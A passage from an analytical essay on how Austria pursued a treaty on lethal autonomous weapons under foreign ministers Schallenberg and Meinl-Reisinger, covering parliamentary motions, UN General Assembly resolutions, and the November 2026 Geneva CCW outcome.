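Austrian deputies wanted to know what had happened to their 2021 request for a ban. Schallenberg (2023) answered Bayr's question on 26 May 2023 with a long list of statements, working papers and conferences, much of it about nuclear weapons and explosive weapons in towns. On autonomous weapons, he could point to steady activity and the 70 signatures, but not to a mandate to negotiate.

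He was least forthcoming about the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint EU military research and development. Bayr had asked what he had done to keep weapons that can select and attack targets without human control ineligible for the fund, and how successful he had been. He replied in one sentence that the fund was outside his ministry's remit. That may be administratively correct, but in 2021 the National Council had addressed its request to the whole government and "insbesondere" (in particular) to the foreign minister. He could at least have said whether he had raised the matter with colleagues in Vienna or Brussels.

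The opposition kept pressing, and in October 2023 the Social Democrat Katharina Kucharowits introduced a new motion. According to Petra Bayr's *Stoppen wir den Einsatz von Killerrobotern*, it became the basis for a joint motion by all five parties in parliament, submitted on 28 February 2024. Helmut Brandstätter, who co-wrote it, belonged to NEOS, the party of Schallenberg's eventual successor. Schallenberg took part in the committee debate on 22 March, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Außenpolitischen Ausschusses* (2024), and the committee approved the motion unanimously.

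The National Council did the same on 17 April, twelve days before the Vienna conference. The Austrian Parliament's *Einsatz für eine internationale Regulierung von tödlichen autonomen Waffensystemen* (2024) asked the government to keep working "mit Nachdruck" (vigorously) for a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions. The deputies also raised a new concern about the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. In their reasoning, they accepted two ways of keeping human control, either setting the limits of an operation in advance or being able to intervene while it is under way. The first would allow some autonomous weapons, which brought parliament close to the diplomats' two-tier position.

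The vote was unanimous, but there was disagreement about results. Minnich (2024), a deputy from Schallenberg's party, listed the Human Rights Council resolution, the joint statement and resolution 78/241 as successes. According to the Austrian Parliament's record, Kucharowits told the minister that there had been very little movement since 2021, including in Europe, and complained that the EU's AI Act leaves out military uses. Both were right, because Minnich was counting UN texts while Kucharowits was asking about binding rules.

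### The minister's own part

Schallenberg's clearest personal contribution was the 2024 conference. His ministry chose to fund it and attach his name to it, and a foreign minister has a standing to invite other foreign ministers that a head of department lacks. But the four colleagues Human Rights Watch listed as speakers came from Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, none of which is a major military power.

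Officials did much of the rest. Kmentt delivered the 2022 statement and was a key figure in the talks on the 2024 resolution. Klare attributes the closing summary in Vienna to Schallenberg as chair, but Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva, wrote in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that Kmentt read it out. Bilgeri was part of the team behind the 2023 resolution.

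Austria had ten partners in the core group, according to Kmentt: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. The UN's list of sponsors includes Brazil only from 2024. Costa Rica held the first of the regional conferences in February 2023, eight months before Austria submitted its first draft resolution. A week before that draft, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for a treaty by 2026, which made it easier for hesitant governments to support a mere report.

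The two resolutions might well have come about under another minister, since Austria already had its position and experienced diplomats before Schallenberg took office. This is consistent with his not mentioning autonomous weapons in the General Assembly in September 2024, weeks before his diplomats submitted the second draft resolution. The Vienna conference seems less likely to have happened on the scale it did without a minister who wanted it. Schallenberg had left office before the New York consultations in May 2025.

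## Did Meinl-Reisinger keep the priority after March 2025?

Austria's policy did not change when Beate Meinl-Reisinger took over the foreign ministry. Its diplomats kept asking for a binding treaty, brought a third resolution to the General Assembly in 2025, and joined six other governments in November 2026 in trying to open negotiations in Geneva. An Austrian ambassador repeated the Oppenheimer comparison in 2025. Meinl-Reisinger has been much quieter on the subject than Schallenberg was in Vienna. Her fullest known remarks date from one week in New York in September 2025, and no major speech of hers devoted to autonomous weapons is known.

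### What she said in New York

As president of the Security Council in September 2025, South Korea convened an open debate on AI and international security. Governments outside the Council could take part, and Meinl-Reisinger spoke for Austria when the debate resumed on 25 September. Her speech runs to a little under 500 words in the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*. She set out four priorities: respect for international law, the use of AI in mediation and peacekeeping, protection against disinformation, and a global system of AI governance that includes poorer countries.

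Meinl-Reisinger discussed autonomous weapons under the first of these, in three sentences that make up less than a tenth of the speech. She said the weapons raised grave ethical, legal and security concerns, warned that "the window for effective action is closing rapidly" and asked the international community to "move forward with regulation".

Her warning is almost word for word what Schallenberg had said in Vienna. Her demand is weaker, because "regulation" can also mean a voluntary code. She did not mention a binding instrument, the two-tier approach or meaningful human control, although other speakers that afternoon did. Ecuador's foreign minister wanted a legally binding framework that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Holy See asked for a binding instrument and an immediate moratorium, and Guatemala supported the joint appeal by the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General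 for negotiations. Bulgaria, a NATO member, endorsed the two-tier approach by name, although its minister also wanted to keep a technological edge over adversaries. It was Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, who made the moral claim at the centre of Schallenberg's case, saying that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines".

Governments can easily make general statements of concern in such a debate. The foreign minister of Belarus warned that weapons might begin to take decisions independently and said that AI had to be under human control, yet Belarus had voted against both of Austria's earlier resolutions. A listener unfamiliar with the background would have struggled to tell from Meinl-Reisinger's three sentences that Austria wanted much more than Belarus did.

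But she was speaking about AI in general that afternoon, and in May her diplomats had told other governments in the same city that only a binding instrument would be enough. The omission therefore suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons was not among the points she most wanted to make, rather than that Austria's policy had changed.

She addressed the General Assembly on the same day. The summary of her speech in United Nations (2025) has one sentence on autonomous weapons, in which she said that neither they nor growing nuclear arsenals would "make our world a safer one". About six sentences cover Gaza and two cover Ukraine. Nuclear weapons, Austria's oldest disarmament cause, got no more space than autonomous weapons, so disarmament as a whole had become a lower priority than the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

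Schallenberg left autonomous weapons out of his speeches to the Assembly in both 2023 and 2024. Meinl-Reisinger brought them back into Austria's yearly address, though only in a single sentence.

That week she also gave an interview to APA, the Austrian news agency, which VOL.AT published in machine translation as *Lots of Fat, Little Impact*. Most of it is about UN reform. Asked about Austria's candidacy for the Security Council, she said Austria led in some areas, such as the control of nuclear and biological weapons, and added that a new threat was emerging from automated weapons combined with AI.

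Meinl-Reisinger's diplomats would probably not have grouped autonomous weapons with weapons of mass destruction. Speaking to Asian governments in April 2026, Kmentt stressed that they don't belong in that category, because manufacturers will sell them at fairly low prices and they will spread easily.

On 13 November 2025 Meinl-Reisinger reported to the cabinet on the week in New York. The three-page report from her ministry (BMEIA), *Hochrangige Woche der 80. VN–Generalversammlung vom 22. bis 29. September* (2025), summarises her Assembly speech as a call for lasting peace in Ukraine and the Middle East and a commitment to a rules-based order. It mentions the debate on AI twice, once in a list of events and once as an occasion on which she had promoted Austria's candidacy for the Security Council. It does not mention autonomous weapons, although she had spoken about them that week. It also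 leaves out a General Assembly committee's approval of Austria's resolution on them, which came a week before she reported to the cabinet but after the period the report covered.

### The third resolution

The diplomatic work continued with little visible help from the minister. Its first event under her was two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which resolution 79/62 had ordered before she took office. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 96 states attended. That is about half the UN's membership, a modest turnout in a city where nearly every government keeps a permanent mission. Kmentt thought the meeting was useful mainly because it gave the chair of the Geneva expert group a wider range of views than that group usually hears.

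Austria submitted its next draft resolution in October 2025. The General Assembly document of 14 October lists 21 sponsors, and the draft had 31 by the time the First Committee approved it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly's vote a year earlier was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, so Austria kept nearly all its support while the number of votes against doubled.

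The list of sponsors had changed more than the vote. Fifteen NATO members sponsored the first resolution in 2023, and three sponsored the second. Only Belgium remained in 2025, after Croatia and Norway dropped out. Of the 31 sponsors that year, twelve came from Latin America and the Caribbean and only four, including Austria, from the European Union. Most of the NATO sponsors had left while Schallenberg was minister, so Meinl-Reisinger can't fairly be blamed for the trend. But a treaty is supposed to restrain the armies that can build these weapons, and fewer of the countries with such armies now sponsored Austria's text.

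The resolution asked for little. It called on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty along two-tier lines but did not call for one. It also dropped the previous year's one practical measure, a round of consultations, and instead encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without specifying where or how.

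Stop Killer Robots was extremely disappointed that the text again did not reflect what the campaign sees as the majority's wish for immediate negotiations. It also recognised that the text was cautious in order to support the Geneva group in the last year of its mandate without prejudging the result. Kmentt also said that the resolutions "democratize" the discussion by including states that are not in the CCW or cannot afford to follow it.

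Not seeking a resolution to launch talks in New York was a defensible tactic in 2025. Such a resolution would have given Russia and others an excuse to stop cooperating in Geneva, a year before the CCW was due to decide. But the tactic left Austria without a second process under way when that decision came due.

The Assembly returned to the subject in autumn 2026, and 163 states voted in favour of the resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Since 2023, yes votes in committee or in the full Assembly have stayed between 152 and 166. Support for cautious texts was near-universal from the start, and three more years of resolutions have not measurably increased it.

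### The bid for the Security Council

At the UN, Meinl-Reisinger worked most actively to win Austria a Security Council seat for 2027 and 2028, in an election due in June 2026. She wrote in her cabinet report that the Austrian delegation had reached about 150 states at a high level during the week in New York, and that she had personally spoken with representatives of 92.

The campaign probably helped efforts towards a treaty a little but also kept them in the background. A small country running for the Council has to show what it contributes to the UN, and Austria's record on disarmament is one of its best arguments. Kmentt promised in April 2026 that, if Austria was elected, its engagement on disarmament would shape its work on the Council. But candidates need votes from every region, which favours uncontroversial subjects. When Meinl-Reisinger described her talks with Caribbean, Pacific,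 African and Arab states, the common theme was climate change.

A Security Council seat would be a poor way to get a treaty. A member can organise debates like South Korea's and keep a subject in view, but any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. They include Russia and the United States, both of which campaigners blame for holding up binding rules. In the APA interview, Meinl-Reisinger criticised states that use the veto whenever their own interests are at stake, naming Russia, and admitted that abolishing it was unrealistic for now.

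### A ban at home

Austria could have banned autonomous weapons on its own territory without other countries. The Greens, who had governed with Schallenberg's party until March 2025 and then went into opposition, proposed a national ban in parliament that same month. They proposed one again in June 2026, which suggests that the first motion had not led to a law.

The Social Democrat Laimer had already put the idea to Schallenberg in 2021, and the Social Democrats have been in government since March 2025. The Greens can be criticized similarly, since they spent five years in government without passing the law they began to demand after they left.

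Austria's parliament set a good precedent in December 2007, when it banned cluster munitions about half a year before governments adopted the international treaty against them. A national ban on autonomous weapons would require the government to define exactly which weapons it means, including whether an air-defence gun that fires by itself is allowed. Other countries could then examine a working legal text rather than a list of principles. The ban would also settle what Austrian companies may build, though it would not restrain any of the armies that worry Austria.

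Adopting a national definition before the international talks produce one might leave Austria's negotiators without the room they need to compromise on wording. That would be a stronger reason to wait if the talks were close to agreeing on one.

### Geneva, November 2026

Kmentt had reason to call 2026 "a decisive year" and to describe the expert group as close to finishing, with only a few countries still hesitating. Since 2024 the group's Dutch chair had been revising a "rolling text", a draft list of elements for an instrument, after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus.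 The chair of the preparatory meeting for November said, in a transcript published by the United Nations, that the group had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

That last phrase kept the main dispute, whether any rules would be binding, out of the text. Delegates had agreed on much of what the rules might contain but had postponed that question, so Russia could accept the report without accepting a treaty.

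The Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal in August. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that the November conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules. Before the conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

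The figures 42, 70 and 98 count different things, so they do not form a single rising trend. The first two measure support for using a particular draft in a particular forum, which a government could give while hoping for a declaration rather than binding law. The 98 governments wanted binding law, a more demanding position, which makes the last figure the most impressive of the three. Under the consensus rule, a single objection could still block them.

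The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, with its 128 participating states agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Reporters described the result differently. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) cites the conference chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that states would start drafting an international instrument. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Imogen Foulkes wrote that they would start discussing options and had two years to suggest rules that could be legally binding or optional. Both descriptions are fair, because the compromise allowed each side to interpret it in its own way.

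Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and put most of the blame on Russia. Both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The American position is more disappointing for Austria, because the United States had signed Austria's joint statement in 2022.

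Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could view it pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to just talk about the issue "for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, much as Schallenberg had in Vienna two and a half years earlier.

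Nakamitsu has a point if one compares the new mandate with the old. Since 2023 the expert group had been allowed only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and it may now work on the instrument itself. That is progress for a body that spent three days of a session in 2022 without any official standing. It is still a defeat compared with the seven governments' proposal, which called for negotiations. The 2026 deadline set by Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, will pass without a treaty or any formal talks on one.

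There is little sign that a more prominent Austrian minister would have changed the result. The 98 governments did not need persuading, and a speech from Vienna was unlikely to move Russia. A minister might have made a difference with the European governments that had stopped sponsoring Austria's resolutions, since pressure from NATO members could at least have made it more awkward for the United States to refuse.

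The mandate also poses a risk for Austria. Delegates could fulfill it by producing voluntary guidelines in 2028, and a government that opposes a treaty could then say that the work is finished.
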